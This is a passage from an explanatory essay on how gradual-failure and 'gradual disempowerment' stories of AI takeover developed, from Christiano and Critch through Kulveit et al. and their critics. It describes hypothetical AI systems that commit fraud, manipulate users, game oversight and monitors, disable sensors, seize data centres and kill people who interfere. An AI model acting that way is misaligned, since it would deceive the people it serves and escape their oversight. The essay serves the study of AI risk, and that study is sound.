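But Carlsmith deals only with systems that seek power. He argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do no more damage than its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to stop it. It is then hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. This is a serious objection to Part I if the systems in it are passive, but a much weaker one if they resist correction, as Christiano later said he expected in the catastrophic versions.

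By September 2021 the two parts had become standard references, abbreviated "WFLL 1" and "WFLL 2". A taxonomy posted on the Alignment Forum that month compared seven stories of AI takeover, including both parts, by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. It classed both parts as slow stories with many systems and distinguished them by the goals the systems learn in training. It also made explicit a condition that Christiano had left in the background, that strong competition is probably needed to explain why people keep deploying such systems after others have warned about the long-term results.

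In late 2022, Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed the main accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* listed the strengths and weaknesses of each. They liked Part II because it could plausibly follow from scaling up existing methods, and because a power-seeking system could game whatever test its developers used. But they thought it was too unspecific about which systems people would have automated, much as Ngo had, and asked why governments would not simply require human decision-makers in the military. They had so far seen little evidence of power-seeking emerging in real systems.

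Part I had the advantage that people could already see smaller versions of it, for instance in social media and scientific malpractice. The reviewers weren't sure whether it involved power-seeking. They noticed that Christiano's later comments suggested it did, but analysed a version without power-seeking because many readers remembered the story that way and because that version differed most from the other stories. One weakness they listed was that, without an adversary, it was less believable that people would be unable to fix things. This is the same objection as Carlsmith's, but here it applies to a version that Christiano probably didn't hold.

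Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind grouped Part I with Andrew Critch's production web in a separate category, for catastrophes caused by interactions among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop. The team's consensus story involved a system that deliberately seeks power, and the team said it had not analysed the many-systems case very much.

Ngo, who had lowered his credence in Part II, was meanwhile writing a more technical case for concern with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how training might produce systems that seek power, and near the end it sketches how they could get it. In one sketch, AI assistants manipulate their users and make more and more decisions until they effectively run large organisations. In a later revision, Ngo and his co-authors write that many alignment researchers worry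 mainly about a "more gradual erosion of human control" of this sort, and cite both of Christiano's stories. The bibliography dates both to March 2019, although the second came out in 2021.

By then, gradual failure was a familiar enough worry that Ngo and his co-authors attributed it to "many" of their colleagues, but their paper gave it only one sentence and a short sketch. Hubinger's team had used the post to illustrate deception, and Carlsmith had cited it while building an argument about power-seeking. The taxonomy and the DeepMind review examined the stories directly, mostly to classify them and compare their assumptions.

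The same is true of some other work that Kulveit and colleagues later cited as related to their own. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a classification of large-scale risks from AI. It clearly includes a gradual-failure story, but only as one entry in a list of risks. In that story, control passes gradually to AI systems under competitive pressure, until the economy no longer needs people.

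People in AI safety therefore recognized the 2019 post early. In 2020, those surveyed gave its two scenarios about as much credence as any others they were offered, and by early 2021 people in the field thought highly of the post. Research devoted to the slow loss of control came late, however. Niplav had asked for somebody to develop the idea in more detail, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked much the same of the whole field, but through 2024 most people who took up the post explained it, classified it or cited it in support of something else.

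## Why did researchers dispute the 2021 stories of automated firms?

Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano each published a detailed gradual-failure story in spring 2021, a week apart. In both, automated companies fill the world with goods while people lose track of how the economy works and end up dead or powerless. They disagreed about the cause. Critch thought competition between firms could ruin humanity even if each firm's AI served its owners fairly well. Christiano thought this could hardly happen unless the AI systems themselves were misaligned, and he and several others argued the point at length in the comments on Critch's post.

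### The production web

Critch told his story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one. He had already been working towards the story in 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which he wrote with David Krueger that year, treats unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction caused by automation. In a post that November, he urged researchers to study settings with many people and many AI systems, but he gave no concrete story about how humanity might die out.

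The 2021 story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can also direct their staff for them and help settle conflicts. As it spreads through nearly every industry, firms that hold back from using it fall behind, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive.

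The most automated firms close deals faster than anyone else, and they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, land, buildings and power, while others can use robots to make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside companies. One member develops an engineering version of the management software, which can upgrade the original. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

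Goods are now extremely cheap. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without the paper trail they would need for a useful audit. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Legal cases against the firms are weak because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on those factories for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

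Critch cites Scott Alexander's ascended economy as an earlier version of the idea. Alexander wondered how companies could ever lose their link to human customers. In Critch's story, the companies keep those customers for years, and their cheap goods are a large part of why nobody stops them.

### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

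Humanity dies out in every version, and the fastest takes little more than a year to get out of control. In that version, software agents that trade in a new digital currency give away houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. They also give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation as house prices fall.

These versions share what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in the comments as tkgilbert that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain this kind of failure better than any particular firm's behaviour.

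In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop. When a firm keeps a slow human step, a faster rival takes its business. This pushes the economy back towards automation, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature.

The idea changes which remedies look promising. It is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. Similarly, Critch thought that aligning or shutting down a particular company's AI would not be enough to stop the process, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. He still considered both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary. He admitted that nobody had worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

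A second pair of stories applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its system reports one. The response is automatic in one story, and in the other a human team has instructions to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both stories. Better sensors would help, but Critch thought that deterring threats with threats was also a cause.

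Critch kept competition at the centre of the gradual-failure story in his 2023 classification of risks with Stuart Russell.

### Are the firms' AI systems aligned?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy did not see why these stories called for anything beyond ordinary alignment research. She argued that the management assistants were plainly not pursuing their owners' goals, so they were misaligned in the usual sense. She agreed that having many AI systems raised some extra technical problems, such as that systems serving different users faithfully might still get stuck in a result that was bad for all of them. But she didn't find these problems in Critch's scenarios. Critch asked her to point to a single decision in the stories that showed a system to be badly misaligned with its user.

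Christiano shared Kosoy's impression and went through the story almost line by line. He asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI served the shareholders. An aligned firm would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, and then give the proceeds to its owners. Christiano asked where in the story it stops giving them the proceeds. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, and why machines that could secure electricity for new factories wouldn't make the same effort to secure food and oxygen.

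Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees. Nearly perfect alignment is not always good enough. If each of a million decisions preserves 99.99% of what matters and the losses compound, practically nothing is left at the end.

Critch's main example was an automated chief executive that starts out well aligned. The board meets with it regularly and corrects it. Eventually the board decides that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will become less aligned with what the board wants, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch compared this pattern to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. A table with invented payoffs illustrates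 it for two boards, with A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A is therefore better off dropping them whatever B does. The same is true for B, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining. He wrote that he had thought this reading of the stories was obvious, and apologised for not saying it more often.

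Christiano's objection concerns the bottom right corner of the table. When both boards drop their check-ins, they lose only if the AI serves them worse when nobody is checking. He considered such a system clearly misaligned, because an agent that keeps its employer happy day to day while drifting away from what the employer really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. With a properly aligned system, the boards could stop checking and be no worse off.

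Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If each check-in took a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

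Christiano had the stronger argument about the story as written. Critch described the firms' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from the early days of the software. When Christiano said that this made the firms misaligned, Critch accepted the word, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned". Still, boards might well deploy systems that fall short of Christiano's standard, and competition would give them a reason to. Carl Shulman, who otherwise sided with Christiano, thought competitive pressure was the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

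One commenter also doubted that serving shareholders is the right test, noting that companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who own them. For example, a company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

### Could aligned AI negotiate a way out?

Kosoy thought Critch's worry about bargaining had merit, but that if each AI system served its owner, the owners could ask their systems to design more cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw some chance that others would do the same. She therefore found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would largely solve the problem of cooperation, although she wanted more research. Another reader asked why the automated chief executives in Critch's example didn't propose a deal to one another,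 since each could foresee the outcome.

Shulman made a similar argument about governments. They regulate companies and invade small countries for much lesser reasons, so he thought they would surely act to prevent their own deaths. If their AI advisers were honest, they would learn of the danger in time. There were also few enough major powers to make a bargain feasible. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. The major powers could give up some speed and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought reaching such a bargain was more like avoiding nuclear war than like agreeing on climate policy, but he said the situation could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone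 could stop them.

Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century and unintentionally causing human extinction. He put at most about a 3% chance on a takeover by a single power. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the dangers.

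Another commenter tried to build a case that would meet Shulman's objection. In this scenario, military leaders wrongly believe that their AI systems are very good at strategy. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and a war starts and moves too quickly for anyone to intervene. Everyone has tried to do what was best for their own side. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The commenter was less sure, because an AI system's success in other fields could mislead people about its skill at military strategy, and competition would make them eager to deploy it before checking. This is probably the discussion's best attempt to describe a disaster without intent misalignment, but it requires AI that is powerful enough to run a war and poor at predicting where the war will lead.

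### How much does it cost to keep human values?

Critch's deeper worry was that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other goals, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny, because an investor who cares about human welfare can still save nearly everything and spend the rest on people.

He gave an example in which the average saver puts aside 99% of income and one person puts aside 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of the world will have fallen by about half. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, then:

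final share ÷ initial share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The less thrifty saver loses about 31% of their share while the whole economy grows 10,000-fold, but still ends up with nearly 7,000 times their original wealth. Christiano pointed out that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers. Companies might move to countries with low taxes, but he expected this to have an even slower effect and to matter much less than the seizure of property in wars. He thought the forces Critch described were too weak to matter "before the end of time" unless single-single alignment turned out to be hard.

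Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when firms and countries are racing. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business develops within one of them, and the change is too subtle for leaders on either side to call a meeting about it. The subculture makes its country more productive, and by the time the rival country feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer control it. The rival then allows a similar subculture of its own.

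Christiano asked why the efficient subculture should win against people who cared about human flourishing but invested just as hard. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it. He also used Wei Dai's idea that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. A simple goal such as producing more is easier to agree on than a complicated one such as protecting what humans care about.

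Christiano called this a "totally different claim" and asked for a concrete example. He asked why the Chinese and American industries that make some product would cooperate with each other better than China and the United States do. An American firm that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but ordinary profit-seeking firms can make the same deal on behalf of owners who care about people, so it doesn't show why firms that pursue only production would outcompete them.

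Critch's case needs the example that Christiano wanted, but Critch never gave it. He would have to show that a firm gains a specific advantage by neglecting its owners' interests, and that the advantage is large enough to matter before the owners or their governments can agree to stop. Christiano and Kosoy would have to show that people can build AI that stays faithful without constant supervision, and that it would be ready before competition pushed firms into using something worse. Christiano's savings calculation doesn't address whether such AI would be ready in time. It describes the disadvantage of having human values once aligned systems exist, with little on the disadvantage of waiting for those systems.

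Much of the dispute was about what new researchers should work on. Critch wanted them to work on cooperation and governance, because large technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted. Christiano read this as advice to junior researchers, thought it was mistaken, and hoped the exchange would help them decide. Rohin Shah thought the story needed both failures, so largely fixing either one would make it implausible. He leaned slightly towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought each person's own interests mattered more. Critch emphatically agreed about personal interests, and wrote that he was not asking Christiano to give up alignment work.

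### Christiano's second story

Christiano had written his own story a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* appeared on 7 April 2021. He did not offer it as his main forecast. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse.

The story opens with a boom. AI runs factories, designs robots and directs investment, and both the United States and China are afraid to slow down. People can no longer follow the reasons for a factory design or an investment, so they judge AI systems by results. At first some of the results are fraudulent. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages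 that would have revealed it.

In one of the stories, people respond sensibly to fraud by penalising a system whenever anyone later discovers one, and by adding cameras, satellites, auditors and a second layer of auditors to check the first. This works, and life gets better by every measure people have. But each improvement trains the systems to make sure that nothing will look wrong afterwards, which doesn't quite guarantee that nothing is wrong. As the economy gets more complicated, AI also takes over the design of the monitoring. People train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but a system trained to find alarming stories will always find some, and eventually nobody can tell which are real.

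Finally the systems disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. In Christiano's story, the world goes from "kind of weird" to the singularity in about three years. He considered that a bit fast and thought anything from three to 30 years was possible.

The people in this story do much of what Critch recommended. They regulate, sign treaties and build increasingly elaborate oversight, but still fail. When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were, so the failure didn't come from some machines preventing others from helping people. Each machine searches for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, and together they produce a world that looks excellent but has no place for humans. The "outer" failure in the title means that the systems faithfully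 pursue the goal they were trained on, but that goal is wrong. Christiano thought such faithful generalisation was one of the least realistic parts of the story.

He thought coordination mattered too, and listed several things that could have prevented the disaster, including a deal made in advance, wiser institutions, a sufficiently competent world government and a way of building aligned AI. Shah reviewed the two stories together because they were so similar, and thought they differed mainly in framing. Critch presented a failure of coordination, and Christiano a failure of intent alignment.

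The dispute makes Christiano an awkward forerunner of the work that began in 2025, which claims that intent alignment is not enough. Critch had defended a position close to this, and Christiano had argued against it. Christiano accepted that AI posed existential risks beyond intent alignment, but he wrote that intent alignment would be enough to avoid the danger in the production web. Critics of the 2025 thesis have since raised much the same objection.

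### How the two posts fared

LessWrong's readers noticed both posts, and the moderators curated Critch's. In April 2024, Critch's post had 272 karma and Christiano's had 241, close to the 244 for the post that won the 2021 Review. Users nominated 452 posts for that Review and wrote assessments of 149, and 238 people voted. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists Christiano's story 18th and Critch's post 20th. Both received $400, in the third tier of awards, according to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*. These were good results, but well short of the first place Christiano's 2019 post had won.

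*Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reproduces the only written assessment of Critch's post, by Adam Shimi. He called the post "one of the most important ever written" on its subject, because it showed that a catastrophe doesn't require any agent to take over the world, and he had made everyone he mentored in alignment study it. He was less convinced by the assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. Another user replied that the biggest problems do involve agents with goals of their own, and that the post, though well written, distracted people from those problems.

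Critch told Christiano that researchers concerned with existential risk would probably continue, for "the next 3-5 years at least", to overlook what happens when many people delegate to many AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared a little under four years after Critch's post.

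## What does gradual disempowerment add, and how far has it spread since 2025?

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation once economies, cultures and states stopped needing them, even if no AI system sought power. Its lead authors are Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, and Raymond Douglas. Their four co-authors include David Krueger, who had written about extinction risk with Critch in 2020, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

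### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies and governments often treat people badly, but over the long run they have also helped humanity grow richer, live longer and increase in number. Kulveit and colleagues think people keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, which they call explicit control. People also exert implicit control without trying to, because institutions can't work without them. A king who lets the peasants starve will soon have no grain and no army, so even a selfish king has a reason to feed them.

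The paper's argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures roughly serve human interests today.
2. They do so partly because of explicit control and partly because they rely on human labour and thought.
3. The more they rely on AI instead, the less well they will serve people.
4. AI systems may pursue whatever these institutions already reward more ruthlessly than people would, which widens any existing gap between the rewards and what people want.
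5. When one of these systems stops serving people, the others become more likely to follow.
6. If this continues, people could lose their influence for good. That would be an existential catastrophe, and it might end in extinction.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they rely on them. If laws and democratic habits have mattered more, AI could take over most work without such dire results. A later forum post, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, questions the argument's starting assumption that society is still healthy enough to notice its institutions drifting away from human interests.

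In the economy, wages support both forms of control. Firms need workers and have to pay them, and workers spend the money on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their influence as customers. They also stop making the decisions. Cody Fenwick's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes how people might experience this. The first firms to adopt AI do well, so their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI system, and the share price plummets because the system's strategy was better.

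Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A song or a political idea used to spread only if people liked it enough to repeat it. Once AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and serve as companions for some of them, ideas can spread because they suit the systems or the firms behind them. A media company might use AI to make its programmes more addictive, then find that the same methods work for political persuasion.

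States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that runs very efficiently on AI but gives its citizens little real say in decisions.

### From taxes to representation

Taxation is the clearest example of how implicit control might fail. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect this reason to weaken once most revenue comes from the profits of AI companies. In the invented example below, a country's public revenue triples after automation.

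| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages and workers' spending | 80 | 15 |
| Revenue from company profits | 20 | 285 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Loss if half the workers stop paying | 40 (40%) | 7.5 (2.5%) |
| Loss if a fifth of company profits move abroad | 4 (4%) | 57 (19%) |

The loss from a tax strike is easy to work out:

share of revenue lost = workers' share of revenue × fraction of workers who stop paying

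Before automation, a large strike would cripple the government, so ministers have to listen to workers. Afterwards, ministers would barely notice a strike, but they would be terrified if the companies threatened to leave. The government has three times as much money as before and could easily afford generous welfare, but it has much less to lose by withholding it.

Governments depend on people for force as well as money. A ruler who sends soldiers to break up a protest has to worry that they will refuse, and human clerks can stall. Automated police and officials remove both worries. Elections may continue, but politicians have more to gain from pleasing the companies that fund the state than from pleasing voters, and they can change the rules in small ways until the vote decides very little. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related problem the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries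 whose governments live on oil and neglect their people.

The oil comparison supports the idea that the source of a government's income matters, but it also suggests that the outcome isn't fixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Pensioners in rich democracies have a lot of political influence, largely because they vote, even though most no longer work. These cases don't refute the argument, since Norway still needs its workers and pensioners live among people who expect to retire. But they suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, though it is hard to say for how long.

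### Why one system can't easily rescue another

People losing economic power could try to regain it through politics, by taxing AI companies heavily and paying everyone an income, or by requiring companies to keep humans in important jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion. Each success would make them richer, which would make the next law easier to defeat. Culture may not help either, because AI gives companies and governments new ways to influence what people believe, and divided or distracted citizens find it harder to organise.

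"Gradual Disempowerment" answers the natural objection that people would notice and stop the process. People might well notice, but they would have to repair each system with the help of others that were also failing.

Fenwick summarises the paper's suggested remedies. Researchers could develop measures of human and AI influence and watch for warning signs. Governments could require human oversight and tax AI revenue progressively. People could also have AI delegates that represent their interests and are good enough to compete with other systems. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and AI systems in line with human values, not just each system with its user.

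By the reasoning in the previous section, a state that taxed AI heavily, as proposed, would also come to depend heavily on AI. The money would protect people only if something other than the state's need for them, such as a constitutional right to a share, made the state pass it on to them.

### A slow build-up and a sudden collapse

A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described another kind of slow catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. In the decisive version, the catastrophe is abrupt, as Bostrom described. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission makes little difference by itself.

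The two hypotheses also differ in how AI relates to the rest of society. On the decisive path, a superintelligence reaches all the important infrastructure, and everything it does strengthens its own position. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each affect some part of society, and trouble in one part causes trouble in others.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario for 2035 called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Criminals break into people's networked mirrors and refrigerators, and deepfakes become nearly impossible to tell from real footage. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Trading algorithms magnify market swings. Then somebody uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once, and society, which might once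 have coped with the blackouts, collapses.

She hoped to bring together two groups of researchers who often treat their concerns as unrelated. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told CNN that his worries about extinction "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies the harm AI already does to people. If ordinary harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, both groups have a reason to work on those harms.

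In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society is visibly in trouble for years before it collapses, whereas the society in *Gradual Disempowerment* could have excellent growth and very little crime. A government that prevented every cyberattack and market crash would have dealt with much of Kasirzadeh's scenario but done little to prevent gradual disempowerment. Her hypothesis also relies on a critical threshold of accumulated harm, but she leaves open where it lies.

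### Would people with loyal AI systems ask for advice?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem if single-single alignment worked. Leaders considering reorganising a company or a ministry around AI could ask an AI system what would happen, and change their plans if it told them they would end up powerless. Shareholders and voters, who also don't want to end up powerless or dead, could vote for a change of course. Greenblatt could imagine some people using AI to deceive others and seize power, but not that the most powerful people would never ask for advice before their own organisations had deceived them. He also thought Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 reply to Critch applied to the new paper.

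Greenblatt didn't think people would need to cooperate for this to work. He relied partly on the "strategy-stealing assumption", which Christiano had named in 2019 after an argument in game theory. In certain games, the first player can't be at a disadvantage, because they could use any winning strategy the second player might have. For AI, the assumption is that people with loyal AI systems can copy whatever an indifferent or hostile AI system would do to gain influence. If they start with 30% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 30% of the influence, and they can decide later what to use it for.

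Kulveit, Krueger and Duvenaud answered that institutions deploy AI more than individuals do, and that those who delay fall behind their competitors. Kulveit pointed out that chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what their institution requires, such as making the company grow. They get money and status in return, and mostly believe they are acting freely. An AI system that served the institution would strengthen these pressures. Kulveit also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align AI with individual people.

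Another person replied with an imagined example of the advice. A wise and harmless AI system tells a citizen that humanity is indeed losing control and would have to reform its governments massively. It says it can't help with anything that might destabilise a government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, and offers some mental health tips instead.

Krueger's main concern was speed. He argued that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to decide is committing "organizational suicide". Greenblatt replied that people could let AI run everything and still ask for advice. His own concern was who would get to spend the profits.

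Krueger then proposed a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and each week the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, provided its humans are sure to stay in charge. Krueger expected Team A to survive, without its humans in charge. Greenblatt objected that B's AI could seek power in the same way as A's and let its humans decide how the resources were ultimately used. B's AI would also have to keep its humans alive, but feeding all of humanity costs only about 1% of the world's output today, and that share would shrink as the economy grew.

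He accepted that B would have a harder time if it still had to solve alignment. Suppose B's lead over A could be anything from minus three months to plus three months, with every value equally likely, and that the winner takes everything. B then has a 50% chance if it doesn't slow down. If it spends an extra month on safety, it wins the race only when its lead is more than a month. Greenblatt guessed that the month would give it a 50% chance of success at alignment, so:

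chance that B wins and keeps control = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of the original chance, which is a large loss, but Greenblatt thought B would have to accept it only once. He blamed the bad outcomes on B failing to align its AI and A not caring about keeping control, and he did not regard those outcomes as gradual disempowerment.

Krueger expected people to keep accepting risk to stay competitive. Even a loyal AI system might offer to build its owner a more competitive successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and many owners would say yes. If seven generations of AI each took that risk independently, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. Greenblatt answered that systems which really wanted to preserve human power would soon get better at aligning their successors. If he is right, the risk in each generation falls quickly and the total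 stays modest. Nobody knows which of them is right, and the rest of the disagreement largely depends on it.

Loyalty might have another disadvantage. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) describes a talk in which Joe Carlsmith distinguished the expense of building and running aligned AI from the disadvantage of having values at all. A system that refuses to break promises or harm bystanders has fewer options than one that will do anything to win. Better alignment methods could reduce the expense but would not remove that disadvantage.

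Another commenter tested the argument with an example of two competing companies. One spends $5,000 a month on a human worker and $5,000 on five AI workers, while the other spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. The commenter argued that investors will choose the second. Greenblatt agreed that humans might all lose their jobs quickly, but said he was claiming only that some humans would keep control and could support everyone else at little cost. He added that this shouldn't reassure a typical person. The commenter took him to mean that one to three people might end up with all the power, and wondered whether even they could remain generous while competing with one another.

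Greenblatt therefore has a strong case against the claim that all humans would lose control, provided that alignment is reliable and continues to take few resources, but a weak case against the claim that nearly everyone would. He admitted that his argument was not conclusive and that competition could in principle leave everyone with almost nothing, but he didn't think the paper had shown how.

Advice itself may also carry a risk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI "oracle" whose influence depends on the course of their relationship. Its index of disempowerment, in simplified notation, is:

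disempowerment = value the person could have secured alone − value they can expect with the oracle

The model measures both values against the goals the person had at the start. In an invented example, a person could achieve 60 alone. If they achieve 75 with advice, the score is −15, which is a gain. If they come to rely on the oracle so much that they can expect only 50, the score is +10, a loss. Their goals haven't changed, but they have fewer ways to pursue them without its help. However, a benevolent oracle's help also counts as a gain under the formula, and Greenblatt has this kind of oracle in mind. The model is therefore a reason to be careful about which systems people consult, but it doesn't show that good advice would fail.

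### Other doubts about the thesis

Even a real loss of power might not be a catastrophe. If people start with all the income, and everyone's income rises fourfold while the whole economy grows 400-fold, they end up much better off but with only 1% of the total. Fenwick allows that a society under benevolent AI could look like a utopia, and that people might one day choose to hand the future to AI systems they consider worthy successors. He thinks the danger is that they could hand it over by accident, perhaps to systems without conscious experience. People with 1% of the income would also have to trust whoever controlled the other 99% to leave them alone.

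At the other extreme, the forum post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the process as the default if nothing worse happens first, and long-term human survival as unlikely. People who accept much the same mechanism can therefore disagree completely about the outcome.

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, listed gradual disempowerment among the concepts he thought AI safety should rely on less, because he believed it lumped several scenarios together. In his account, AI systems that serve human owners will compete and then give the owners whatever is left. That could go badly if fighting uses up everything, if the systems weren't really serving people, or if industrial competition makes the planet uninhabitable first. Larsen doubted that these problems had related solutions. A commenter replied that he was focusing too much on individual owners,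 since a company or state may pursue goals that the people in it don't share.

The reply explains why loyalty to an institution may not be enough, but Larsen's complaint still has merit. Preventing a ruinous arms race requires different policies from keeping governments dependent on taxpayers. *New 80k problem profile*, an introduction to another 80,000 Hours article, describes a similar gap in research on extreme concentrations of power. It isn't yet clear how much of that danger comes from deliberate power grabs, how much from gradual disempowerment and how much from the intelligence curse.

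In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues from sociology that the accounts of both Kulveit's team and Kasirzadeh contain too little conflict. In his reading, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political movements or a change in public attitudes. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who believe that AI will make them powerless may revolt long before it does. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from the technology itself.

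Jedlička is right that it would be unusual for a society to slide into ruin without a serious fight. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička's historical examples support both sides, though. He uses the history of weapons to show that people choose whether to adopt a technology. But he also describes how the success of the atomic bomb project brought military science more money and helped create a military-industrial complex, which is the kind of self-reinforcing growth that worries Kulveit.

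### From one paper to a research field

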